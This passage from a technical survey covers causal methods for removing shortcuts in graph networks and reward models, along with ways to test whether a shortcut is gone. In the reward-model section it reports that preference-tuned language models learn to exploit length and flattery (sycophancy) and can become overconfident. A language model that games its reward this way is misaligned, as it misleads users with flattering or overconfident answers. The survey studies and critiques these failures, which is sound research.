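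| Method | With GAT | With GCN |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.6% | 60.8% |
| IRM | 59.5% | 60.8% |
| VREx | 59.8% | 61.0% |
| CIA-LRA | 63.0% | 65.3% |

About four fifths of the GCN's improvement over ERM came from two of the six tests. Forcing vectors to be similar can also destroy useful information. In a synthetic task with four classes, a simpler version that aligned all nodes of a class across environments fell to 25% accuracy, the same as guessing, when the alignment was too strong. CIA-LRA avoided this by aligning only nearby nodes.

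### Alternatives from 2025

Two methods from 2025 separate causal and shortcut subgraphs in whole graphs, and their authors tested them on shifted data. Halder and colleagues keep two branches in their method, RIG, but change what the shortcut branch learns. Since a shortcut adds nothing to a fully informative causal subgraph, RIG tries to maximise only the information about the label that both subgraphs contain. It alternates between two steps:

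1. With the masks fixed, train two networks to produce matching vectors from the two subgraphs, and use the shortcut's vector to predict the label. This estimates the shared information.
2. With those networks fixed, update the masks and the causal branch to increase the shared information and predict the label.

RIG also uses an idea from GALA, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2023. An assistant model, trained in the ordinary way, divides the training graphs into those it classifies correctly and those it doesn't. RIG then encourages graphs with the same label to have similar causal subgraphs across the two groups.

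The table shows accuracy on synthetic graphs made of a causal piece and a shortcut piece. The column headings show how strongly each piece is associated with the label in training.

| Method | Causal 0.8, shortcut 0.6 | Causal 0.8, shortcut 0.9 | Causal 0.7, shortcut 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.4% | 50.8% | 42.1% |
| Causal Attention Learning | 73.1% | 54.0% | 46.9% |
| GALA | 83.3% | 76.5% | 64.4% |
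| RIG | 83.0% | 77.8% | 65.6% |

GALA already achieved most of the improvement over ERM, and RIG's advantage over GALA, about one point, is smaller than the variation between runs. The assistant model probably accounts for much of the improvement over ERM. Both methods also beat ERM in the first column, where we would expect the assistant to rely more on the causal piece.

*Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (Qiu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses a single branch and no assistant. It reports that a trained network produces shorter vectors for inputs unlike its training data, and it assumes that causal subgraphs vary less between environments than the rest of the graph does. Its method, IDG, scores the graph's links, typically keeps the top half, and favours selections that give both a long vector and a correct prediction.

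On synthetic graphs with unfamiliar base structures, IDG reached 82.5%, compared with 75.5% for the best earlier method and 63.8% for ERM. On coloured digits, IDG reached 55.3%, compared with 49.9% and 27.8%. Gains on real molecules were smaller. In predicting whether molecules with unfamiliar scaffolds are active against HIV, IDG's AUC was 73.2, compared with 72.8 for the best earlier method and 69.6 for ERM.

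Vector length is an indirect sign of causation, because the network also trains on many examples of any common shortcut. Without the term that rewards long vectors, IDG still reached 49.6% on coloured digits, so most of its advantage over ERM there came from other parts of the method. Qiu and colleagues could check the selection directly on the synthetic graphs, where the causal links are known. The term raised the share of causal links that IDG found from 40% to 44%, and 74% of the links IDG selected were causal.

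## Debiasing reward models and preference-tuned language models

Developers often tune language models on human preferences. An annotator reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the chosen ones. If the chosen answers also tend to be longer or more flattering, the model can learn length or flattery in place of quality. This problem is worse than in a classifier, because the tuned model writes new answers that exploit the shortcut.

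### From pairs of answers to a tuned model

A reward model is usually a language model with an extra output layer that gives each answer A a score r(A). Training assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the annotator prefers A₁ to A₂ with probability

σ(r(A₁) − r(A₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

If a reward model scores one answer 2 points above another, it predicts an 88% probability that the first is preferred. The loss for each pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a question doesn't change it.

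The developer then tunes a second language model to write answers with high scores without moving too far from its starting point. In the ideal solution, the probability of an answer is proportional to

(starting probability) × exp(r(A)/β),

where a smaller β means stronger pressure towards high scores. If a flattering opening is worth 2 points, a flattering answer becomes about 7 times as likely relative to an equally good plain one when β = 1, and about 55 times when β = 0.5. Reinforcement-learning algorithms such as PPO and GRPO approximate this solution by sampling answers and scoring them.

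Two common methods simplify this procedure. Best-of-N sampling leaves the language model unchanged, generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that a larger N selects more strongly for high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, using β times the logarithm of (new probability / starting probability) as the score.

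### The causal graph of a preference

Annotators read the answers before choosing one, so this is a causal task. Let C be the quality of an answer, such as its accuracy and relevance, S its surface traits, such as length or agreement with the user, and Y the annotator's choice. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the true reward depends only on the question and C, but doesn't specify why C and S are correlated. If the reason is a common cause U, such as the writer's skill, the graph is S ← U → C → Y, the same as for the molecules, and length doesn't help predict the choice once quality is known.

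Real preference data can contain other arrows as well, and each calls for a different response to the trait.

| Arrow | Example | What the reward model should do |
|---|---|---|
| U → S and U → C | Skilled writers are more accurate and also use more headings | Ignore the headings |
| C → S | Adding a missing step takes more words | Reward the step, not the words |
| S → C | A limit of 20 words forces out a necessary warning | Penalise the loss of the warning |
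| S → Y | Annotators pick the answer that agrees with them | Ignore the agreement and distrust the label |

The last arrow means the graph needs a separate node for the true reward, as the earlier medical graph needed one for the disease. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* defines sycophancy as endorsing a user's false belief when the prompt signals that belief. If annotators reward sycophancy, collecting more preference labels from the same annotators will not correct it.

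Length can be involved in all four rows at once. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) calls such traits partially informative. It points out that preference data alone cannot fully identify which part is spurious, because many reward functions explain the same comparisons. Someone therefore has to decide which part to treat as spurious, or supply extra data.

### Crome: rewritten answers and ties

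Srivastava and colleagues supply extra data with a method called Crome, which needs no list of shortcuts:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, names the attributes that make an answer to the question good.
2. It rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on one attribute, with as few other changes as possible. The better version counts as the preferred one.
3. The method pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie.
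4. It keeps the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or uncertain, and trains on these and the original data.

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) sorts causal remedies into those that weaken the arrow from S to the reward and those that strengthen the arrow from C. Crome's rewrites strengthen the arrow from C, and its ties are meant to weaken the arrow from S.

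If d is the difference between the scores of two tied answers, the loss is

−½[log σ(d) + log σ(−d)].

It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2 points. (The paper's formula subtracts this term from the total loss, which would reward large differences. The accompanying explanation only makes sense if the term is added.)

Rewriting an answer to change one quality often changes others too. Making an answer clearer may also make it shorter, so training on the pair rewards shortness along with clarity. To correct this, Crome reuses the same two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie, since neither answers it. This trains the model to ignore the difference in length.

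This helps only if what the reward model learns from off-topic answers carries over to on-topic ones. A flexible model could learn to score all off-topic answers equally and still use length to score the rest. Srivastava and colleagues also tried on-topic ties, rewriting the rejected answer to match the content of the chosen one while keeping its own style. These ties are also imperfect, because the content never matches exactly. Off-topic ties gave the best results on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, but on-topic ties did best on reWordBench, which applies changes such as paraphrasing that should not affect the ranking. We would expect this pattern if off-topic ties leave some reliance on style.

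The paper's theorem shows that rewrites can recover the true reward, and that having many spurious traits makes this only slightly harder. But the theorem assumes that changing a quality attribute never changes a surface trait, so it does not cover the problem.

The table shows the percentage accuracy on RewardBench of reward models that are built on Gemma-2-9B and compare two answers directly. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons.

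| Method | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.2 | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
| Crome | 87.8 | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Crome's lead over RRM comes almost entirely from safety and reasoning. When the models scored each answer separately, Crome still led on average (85.5 against 83.5) but trailed on hard chat (65.8 against 69.2).

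On reWordBench, Crome did better on 21 of 23 kinds of change. But its accuracy was 19.8% lower than on RewardBench, and RRM's was 21.5% lower, so most of Crome's lead on altered inputs was already there on unaltered ones. Some of the gain probably also comes from the knowledge in Gemini, which did the rewriting. When the weaker Gemma-3-27B did it instead, Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench shrank from 5.3 points to 2.6.

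### Choosing the ties that matter

The effect of ties is easier to analyse in a simplified model. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, study DPO with a score that is a weighted sum of quality features and spurious features. Drawing on earlier work by some of the same researchers, they name two ways for a spurious feature to gain weight. Chosen answers may have more of it on average, or differences in the feature may correlate with differences in quality. Both are properties of the data distribution, so more comparisons from the same source don't help. (If choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly and depended only on the quality features, unlimited data would bring the spurious weights to zero. Lasting reliance therefore needs some departure from that formula, such as annotators who respond to the trait directly.)

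The two answers in a tie are equal in quality, and labelling the pair once with each answer as the winner removes any average difference in the trait. The tie's effect on the model is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the gap between the model's current scores for the two answers. A gap of 2 produces 76% of the maximum effect, a gap of 0.2 produces 10%, and a gap of zero produces none. Moya and colleagues therefore select the ties with the largest gaps, which requires only running the model.

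They tested this on a small Llama model tuned to recommend one of two hotels. Seven irrelevant fields, such as the age of the building, were associated with the better hotel in training and the worse one in the test. The tuned model was right 92.1% of the time with 500 selected ties, compared with 74.6% with 500 random ties. In a second task, where the preferred answer usually contained more emojis, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. Testing tuned models on a reversed shortcut is more direct than using a benchmark average. But the experimenters knew the shortcut and could edit it more precisely than anyone can edit flattery.

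*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) labels every tie against the existing style bias and weights the ties so that the average difference in style is zero when training starts. According to the paper, this leaves the correlation between style and factual content in place.

### CausalRM: two representations of an answer

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, change the reward model itself. Their method, CausalRM, divides the internal representation of an answer into a causal vector and a non-causal one:

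- The reward depends only on the causal vector, and a penalty limits how much information that vector holds.
- A decoder has to reconstruct the original representation from both vectors together, so neither can simply go blank.
- A second network tries to predict the annotator's choice from the non-causal vector, and training changes that vector to make it fail.

They call their goal causal invariance and describe it as a reward insensitive to non-causal traits, but their formula requires the reward to be independent of those traits. As with the molecules, the two requirements differ, because a reward that is insensitive to length still correlates with it if better answers are longer.

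Their length test has the same ambiguity. They grouped correct maths solutions by length and averaged the scores in each group. CausalRM's averages had a standard deviation of only 0.03, while the other reward models gave longer solutions clearly lower scores. This shows that CausalRM's scores varied little with length across different solutions, but they did not lengthen any given solution to see whether its score changed.

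The planted-shortcut test is stronger. Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones in a set of dialogues. They call this a sycophantic bias, although the phrase doesn't express agreement with anything the user said. In the test data, the phrase appeared in 30% of the chosen answers and 30% of the rejected ones. The table shows how often each reward model picked the right answer. InfoRM limits the information in its representation but does not split it, and GoalRM trains its representation to separate good answers from bad ones.

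| Reward model | Without the phrase | With the phrase | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.6% | 59.2% | −11.4 |
| GoalRM | 71.1% | 62.2% | −8.9 |
| InfoRM | 70.8% | 66.8% | −4.0 |
| CausalRM | 72.3% | 70.6% | −1.7 |

In 68% of training pairs, exactly one answer contained the phrase, and that answer was the chosen one 94% of the time. In the test, exactly one answer contained the phrase in 42% of pairs, and in those pairs the phrase predicted the chosen answer no better than chance. A model that always picked the answer with the phrase in those pairs, and kept its usual accuracy on the rest, would score about 62% on the test. The standard reward model did no better.

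It is less clear why CausalRM is robust to the phrase. Because the phrase predicts the annotator's choice, the second network penalises encoding it in the non-causal vector, while the preference loss rewards encoding it in the causal one. Both losses push the shortcut into the part that determines the reward, as the uniform loss in Causal Attention Learning does. Only the limit on information counteracts this, and InfoRM has such a limit too.

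### Training against a known shortcut

The next two methods generate examples of a shortcut and train a language model to avoid it. *C2PO* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to write a sound chain of reasoning for each question, then rewrite it to reach a wrong answer through a named shortcut. One such shortcut is word overlap. A model that counts shared words may wrongly answer that "The judge thanked the actor" implies "The actor thanked the judge". The dataset's 15,388 pairs also cover social stereotypes and a preference for whichever answer comes first.

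Let m be the model's margin in favour of the sound reasoning, based on the average log-probability per token. The loss is

−λ log σ(m) + (1 − λ) max(0, δ − m)².

The pressure from the first term fades as the margin grows. The second term keeps pushing until the margin reaches δ.

On HANS, which tests for reliance on word overlap, a 14-billion-parameter model tuned with C2PO scored 99.6%, compared with 51.2% for DPO. Two of the other methods also scored above 97%, so a high score there doesn't require the extra term. The training pairs came from the same collections as most of the tests, including HANS. On BBQ, which tests for stereotypes, C2PO scored 99.3%, but Feng and colleagues used only the ambiguous questions. The right answer to these is always that the text doesn't give enough information, so a model can reach that score by learning to give that answer every time. On WinoBias, which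 was not a source of training pairs, C2PO and all the alternatives scored about 50%. There is therefore little evidence that C2PO removes biases it was not trained against.

*Beyond Perceptual Shortcuts* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer questions about videos of colliding objects, such as what would happen if one object were missing. In 74% of the training questions, the missing object made no difference, so a model could answer by describing the original video. After ordinary GRPO tuning on 1,000 examples, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the questions that required reasoning fell from 73.9% to 63.1%.

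Their remedy, VideoThinker, first trains a deliberately biased model on only the easy questions. It then tunes the main model to answer correctly, with a small bonus for differing from the biased model. The difference is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' output distributions.

| Training | Collision questions | Questions about expert videos |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.9% | 52.0% |
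| Pulled towards the biased model | 74.3% | 52.6% |
| Pushed away from the biased model | 79.1% | 56.8% |
| Pushed away ten times as hard | 62.2% | 58.4% |

Pulling the model towards the biased one gave two thirds of the improvement on collision questions, so most of that gain cannot come from avoiding the shortcut. Shortcut avoidance better explains the result on expert videos. The bonus also penalises agreement with the biased model where that model is right, which may be why a strong push did harm.

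Wu and colleagues present the push as an approximation to backdoor adjustment. In their graph, the question Q affects both the reasoning T and the superficial observation O, and T and O both affect the answer. Holding Q fixed already blocks the path T ← Q → O, so their adjustment formula reduces to the ordinary conditional probability. The problem is the arrow from O to the answer, which adjustment does not remove.

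### Do the tuned models improve?

A more accurate reward model doesn't necessarily produce a better language model. Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome only with best-of-N sampling. With 32 samples, GPT-4 preferred Crome's selection in 45% of cases and RRM's in 22%, with ties in the rest. Yang and colleagues instead tuned language models with PPO. The table shows averages over five sets of maths problems from outside the training data.

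| Reward model | Reward model's accuracy on pairs | Tuned model's accuracy on problems |
|---|---|---|
| None (before tuning) | – | 80.0% |
| Standard | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 82.2% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 82.5% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 85.6% | 89.6% |

CausalRM improved the tuned model, though only by about a point over GoalRM. InfoRM was nearly as accurate on pairs as the standard reward model, yet tuning with it ruined the language model, and its predicted reward diverged widely from the true accuracy during tuning. In dialogue, answers from the CausalRM-tuned model beat those from the standard one in 55% of comparisons and lost in 12%, but the judge was another language model, which may share some of the biases under study.

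*R-Align* (2026) suggests one reason why accuracy on pairs can mislead. It found that reward models that write out a justification often chose the right answer for unsound reasons. On one benchmark, the rate was 59.0% for one model and 40.0% for another. The paper argues that tuning then amplifies whatever cue the reward model actually used.

Other results from 2026 are more encouraging. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) suppress fewer than 2% of a reward model's neurons, choosing those that correlate most with known biases. They edited reward models with 2 and 7 billion parameters and used them to label preferences. Language models tuned on those preferences did about as well on two chat benchmarks as models tuned using a leading 70-billion-parameter reward model. *CleanRM* (2026) finds that correcting reward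 models for labelling errors makes the tuned language models safer, although random errors are a different problem from shortcuts.

Lamparth and colleagues give the clearest example of a remedy that backfires. They tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a length penalty from the reward.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
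| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Tuning without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues explain that hedging takes words and reward models score confident answers higher, so penalising length pushed the model towards overconfidence. The penalty may also have removed useful content from the answers.

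A length penalty could affect flattery in the same way, although flattery did not change significantly in this experiment. Eight language models wrote 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and the responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

A correction can also reduce a bias on the measure it targets but still fail in use. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method for removing the correlation between reward and length. Across all answers to a set of chat prompts, the method cut the average size of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N sampling compares answers to the same prompt, and in that comparison four of the five reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction. For three of them, this preference was stronger than their original length bias.

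They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can rule this out, even if the true quality of every answer is known, because the same corrected reward can help one starting model and harm another. Of 30 published remedies they surveyed, five lowered true quality in at least one setting, and another twelve improved the answers of tuned models or best-of-N sampling. The published results for all 30 included too little about other biases, such as overconfidence and flattery, to show that the remedy had removed the original bias without another taking its place.

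## Testing whether the shortcut is gone

If a trained model matches its debiased graph, its predictions Ŷ respond to the causal feature C but not to the shortcut S, and certain independences hold. Measuring accuracy on a random split, where the test and training examples come from the same pool, does not test any of these properties.

### Accuracy when the association changes

In the earlier example, S agrees with the label in 90% of the 1,000 images and C agrees in 75%. The table shows the accuracy of four simple models as the agreement between S and the label changes in the test data. The worst group is the combination of label and shortcut value where the model has the lowest accuracy.

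| Model | 90% agreement (random split) | 50% | 10% | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows S | 90% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| Follows C | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Follows S or C at random | 82.5% | 62.5% | 42.5% | 37.5% |
| Follows C or the opposite of S at random | 42.5% | 62.5% | 82.5% | 37.5% |

The model that follows S would score 15 points higher on the random split than a model with the shortcut removed. A higher score on such a split, like most of CD-GNN's, is therefore not evidence that a method has removed a shortcut. A lower score is not evidence either, because the method may just have made the model worse.

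Reversing the association reveals that the first and third models use the shortcut, but it doesn't reveal that the last model has overcorrected. That model scores 82.5% on the reversed data, higher than the model that uses only C. A designer should therefore test several strengths of association and check whether accuracy stays level across them.

Chaibub Neto (2020), in *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models*, tested for a colour shortcut using images of coloured digits. In training, 98% of the images had the colour that went with their label. Across six test sets, this share fell from 98% to 10%. An ordinary network lost more accuracy at each step. An adjusted version, which subtracts the estimated effect of colour from the network's features, stayed accurate throughout. It did worse than the ordinary network at 98%, as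 expected, because colour helps predict the label there.

If test sets differ only in how often each label appears with each shortcut value, accuracy on any of them is a weighted average of the accuracies for each combination of label and shortcut value. Reporting accuracy for each of these groups is therefore more informative than reporting it for any single test set. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) notes that some groups can be missing from the training data, in which case testers have to collect or create examples of them. Results for small groups are also noisy. With 50 images and a true accuracy of 75%, the standard error is about 6 percentage points.

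Unequal group accuracies do not prove that a model uses S. The earlier model that judged book and clothing reviews only by their level of detail had unequal accuracies even though it ignored tone. A small difference between groups can also mislead. In the CelebA diagnosis, the penalised network had almost no gender gap but a very low worst-group accuracy.

### Edits, independence tests and decoding

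The designer can test the arrow S → Ŷ directly by editing only S and counting how many predictions change. This test covers only the traces of S that the edit altered. A model that gives every input the same answer also passes perfectly, so the designer has to edit C as well and check that the predictions change to the new correct answers.

Some shortcuts, such as a patient's age, are hard to edit, but independence tests need only a record of the shortcut S. In an anti-causal task, the test is whether the prediction Ŷ is independent of S given the label Y. Chaibub Neto measured the partial correlation between the predicted probability and colour, given the label. It was clearly different from zero for the ordinary network and close to zero for the adjusted one on all six test sets.

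A partial correlation of zero rules out only a linear association, and a small test set may fail to detect even that. Even full independence allows a model to respond to S in ways that cancel out on average, as in the earlier coin-toss example. These tests can still help in choosing between models. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) found that choosing models by conditional independence worked better than choosing them by validation accuracy. In the example above, choosing by validation accuracy would select the model that follows S.

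Decoding tests whether a second classifier, called a probe, can recover S from the network's internal features. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the rest of the network may not use it. Chaibub Neto trained two kinds of classifier on the same adjusted features. Logistic regression no longer used colour, but a random forest, which can exploit non-linear patterns, still did and lost accuracy when the association changed strongly. Whether the model used the shortcut therefore depended on the classifier trained on the features. A failed linear probe also does not show that the information is absent, because a non-linear classifier may still be able to recover it.

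A probe for S can succeed even if the features contain only C. In the example with 1,000 images, C and S agree 70% of the time, so a probe can guess S from C with 70% accuracy. Running the probe on data where S and the label are independent avoids this problem in anti-causal tasks, because C then carries no information about S.

Maps of which inputs influenced a prediction cannot replace these tests. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that such explanations reflect how salient a feature is rather than how informative it is for the task, and that the methods behind them are not intended to detect shifts in the data.

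### Edits with provable answers

Tests that edit C have two weaknesses. People usually have to judge whether an edit changes the correct answer, and the edits may differ in kind from those the model has learned to ignore. In *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, Dong and Qin (2026) studied a task where they could prove whether each edit changed the correct answer.

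The task is to find a graph's minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all its nodes with the smallest total weight. If all weights differ, a link is outside the tree exactly when it is the heaviest link on some cycle. The network has to say for each link whether it belongs to the tree. Dong and Qin used three edits:

- **Bridge graft:** they attach a second graph through one new link. No cycle can pass through that link, so every original label stays the same.
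- **Two-edge attachment:** they attach a second graph through two new links. This creates a cycle through old and new material, and a separate program confirms that one original link leaves the tree.
- **Weight edit:** they attach nothing, but make an existing link light enough to enter the tree. One other link then leaves it.

Suppose a link of weight 8 in the tree joins nodes A and B. A second graph, whose links all weigh less than 5, attaches to A through a link of weight 0.3. The link between A and B stays in the tree. If the second graph also attaches to B through a link of weight 0.5, the link between A and B becomes the heaviest on a cycle and must be removed.

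The main model was a graph transformer, a network in which every node can exchange information with every other, trained on a million 16-node graphs. On 64-node graphs that it solved perfectly, grafting on a second 64-node graph with a bridge made it change at least one label in 53.3% to 65.9% of cases, depending on the training run. Adding the second graph without a connecting link had about the same effect, so at this size the network was unstable to any added nodes.

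Dong and Qin then trained models to ignore bridge grafts. "Augmentation" means training on grafted graphs with their correct labels. The penalty, with strength λ, discourages any change in the predictions for the original links. The contrastive version instead keeps each link's internal vector similar before and after the graft. The table gives averages over three training runs, with 16-node graphs and 16-node attachments. A "response" is a changed prediction on a link whose correct label had changed.

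| Training | Unwanted changes after a bridge graft | Response to two-edge attachment | Response to weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.91% | 97.6% | 99.5% |
| Augmentation | 0.94% | 76.9% | 99.6% |
| Augmentation and penalty, λ = 10 | 0.56% | 68.9% | 99.5% |
| Penalty only, λ = 10 | 0.52% | 66.0% | 99.5% |
| Contrastive penalty, λ = 1 | 2.02% | 79.0% | 99.5% |

All seven versions of invariance training reduced unwanted changes, from 2.91% of pairs to between 0.52% and 2.02%. Accuracy on unedited graphs barely changed, but the response rate to two-edge attachments fell from 97.6% to between 66.0% and 79.0%. When each trained model was compared with the ordinary model on the same 1,000 attachments, only the ordinary model responded in 179 to 354 cases, and only the trained model responded in 6 to 16.

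A team that used only the weight edit would have missed this loss. It could even have reported an improvement, because with the strong penalty the model both ignored the graft and handled the weight edit correctly on 98.9% of the graphs it solved perfectly, up from 97.0%.

The network probably learned to ignore all attached material because it never changed the answer during training. Invariance training had introduced a shortcut of its own. Even augmentation, which used only correct labels and no penalty, had this effect. Dong and Qin did not establish how the network came to ignore attachments. They suggest training on examples whose attachments do change the answer, but they did not test this.

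A message-passing network did even worse. With a moderate penalty (λ = 1), its response to two-edge attachments fell from 82.5% to 75.1%, while unwanted changes fell only from 8.30% to 7.29%. On 64-node graphs, the transformer's accuracy also dropped after invariance training, so the harm was visible there without a special test.

The experiment does not show which feature of the two-edge attachment exposed the loss. The attachments added material, but they also used unusually light connecting links, and Dong and Qin kept only those that changed the answer. All the graphs came from one synthetic generator. The experiment still shows that two provably valid tests of sensitivity can give opposite results on the same model.

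### Running the network block by block

Invariance might make the loss of response unavoidable. To test this, Dong and Qin kept the ordinary model's weights and changed how they ran it. They split each graph into blocks, pieces that stay connected when any one node is removed, and ran the network on each block separately. A link that forms a block by itself must belong to the tree, so the network doesn't need to predict it.

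A bridge graft adds new blocks but leaves the original ones unchanged, so the network receives the same input for every original block and gives the same answer. A two-edge attachment creates a cycle that merges old and new material into one block, so the network still receives the information it needs.

Unwanted changes fell from 2.91% to zero. The response to two-edge attachments was 98.1%, compared with 97.6% when the network processed the whole graph at once, and the response to weight edits stayed at 99.5%. A network can therefore be both invariant and sensitive on this task.

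Running the invariance-trained models block by block recovered only part of their lost response. For the model with augmentation and the strong penalty, the response rose from 68.9% to 73.4%. These models had apparently learned to discount the relevant links even when they received only the right block.

Dong and Qin also tried restricting the transformer's internal connections to nodes in the same block, along with two similar methods. On 64-node graphs, these partial separations reduced unwanted changes from over 70% of pairs to between 5.7% and 7.6%, but did not eliminate them. One reason is that a node shared by two blocks still has a single internal vector, which can carry information from one block to the other. Running the blocks separately gives each block its own copy of that node.

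The approach also worked for shortest paths, using networks trained separately for that task. An ordinary network changed an answer that provably should have stayed the same on about 6.5% of the graphs it solved perfectly, while the block-by-block version did so on none. But the method depends on knowing how the problem divides into independent parts, and nobody has a comparable rule for separating a bird from its background.

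### Causal methods against ordinary training

Few debiasing studies run all these tests. The large comparisons mostly measure accuracy in new environments, where causal methods have a poor record. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven datasets with a common testbed, DomainBed, and found that carefully implemented ERM did as well as the best published methods. The paper also argued that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, since the designer has no data from the new environment to tune on.

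Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the underlying idea more directly on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education and politics, each with data from several environments. For each task, they used published research to select the features that almost certainly cause the outcome, and a wider set that arguably do. They then trained many kinds of model on each set and on all the features.

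Models trained on all the features had the highest accuracy, within error bars, in both familiar and new environments on all 16 tasks. IRM and four other causal methods did not improve on standard models trained on the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks where Nastl and Hardt could run them. They also drew 500 random subsets of features for each task, and almost none significantly beat the full set. The few exceptions all came from one task, predicting whether a pupil answers a question correctly. These subsets left out the skill that the question tests, which is clearly a cause.

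These results are strong evidence against keeping only the known causes of an outcome, but weaker evidence against keeping all of C, which also includes effects of the label. In the diabetes task, for example, Nastl and Hardt's causal set had four of the 25 features, including education and past smoking, but left out high blood pressure, which they classed as an effect of diabetes. In all five tasks with features classed as effects, adding them to the causes improved accuracy in new environments. The causal sets were also incomplete. The set for hospital mortality contained five of 7,491 features, and in seven of the 16 tasks, models that used the causal sets often did little more than predict the more common label.

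In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation for why extra features help. They assume that a hidden common cause U affects both the features X and the label Y, and that U's distribution differs between environments. P(Y | X) and P(X | Y) can then both change, so there may be no invariant relationship for a method to find.

Suppose Y = X − 2U, where U is 0 in one environment and 4 in another, and X varies around U. Within each environment, Y rises by 1 when X rises by 1. But X and Y both average 0 in the first environment, while X averages 4 and Y averages −4 in the second, so a model trained on the pooled data can learn that Y falls as X rises. A feature that reveals U lets the model recover the correct relationship, even if the feature has no effect on Y, so removing it as a shortcut would do harm.

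A later presentation of this work, *When Shifts Happen — Confounding is to Blame*, reports accuracy in new environments for the same three kinds of feature set. XGBoost is a standard method that combines many decision trees, and GroupDRO trains a model to do well on the group where it performs worst.

| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
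| Ordinary neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| GroupDRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Moving from the causal to the arguably causal features helped every method, but adding the remaining features made little difference and sometimes hurt. IRM also did badly in familiar environments, reaching 71% with all features while XGBoost reached 85%. Its low scores therefore reflect trouble learning the task as well as any failure in new environments.

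### How large a shift the methods need

Defenders of causal methods can reply that many of these datasets lack the kind of shift the methods are meant to handle. Nastl and Hardt partly agree. They state that their findings do not contradict the theory, and in their simulations causal features do better only after a strong shift. They still argue that it is up to proponents to produce real datasets where the methods succeed, and they name pneumonia deaths outside hospital as a promising case.

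*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) calculates the break-even point in a simple linear model. A disease has two causes and two symptoms. In the new environment, the average of one symptom shifts by t for reasons unrelated to the disease, while the other symptom keeps its relation to the disease. The table shows the mean squared error in the new environment for models trained in the old one.

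| Shift t | All four features | Causes and stable symptom | Causes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The error with all features is 1/3 + t²/9. Dropping only the unstable symptom lowers the error once the shift t exceeds about 1.22, but dropping both symptoms lowers it only once t exceeds about 2.45. A study that keeps only the causes therefore needs a shift about twice as large to show any benefit.

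A few labelled examples from the new environment can show which model to use. Kostin and colleagues prove that the number needed is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference in error between the candidate models, subject to a minimum that grows with the number of features. No method can work with far fewer. The choice is easier when the shift is large, because Δ is then large too.

The same threshold appears in the example with 1,000 images. If S agrees with the label 80% of the time in a new hospital, down from 90%, a benchmark from that hospital would still rank a model that follows S above one that follows C, by 80% to 75%. The order changes only when agreement falls below 75%.

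### Benchmarks that do not test shortcuts

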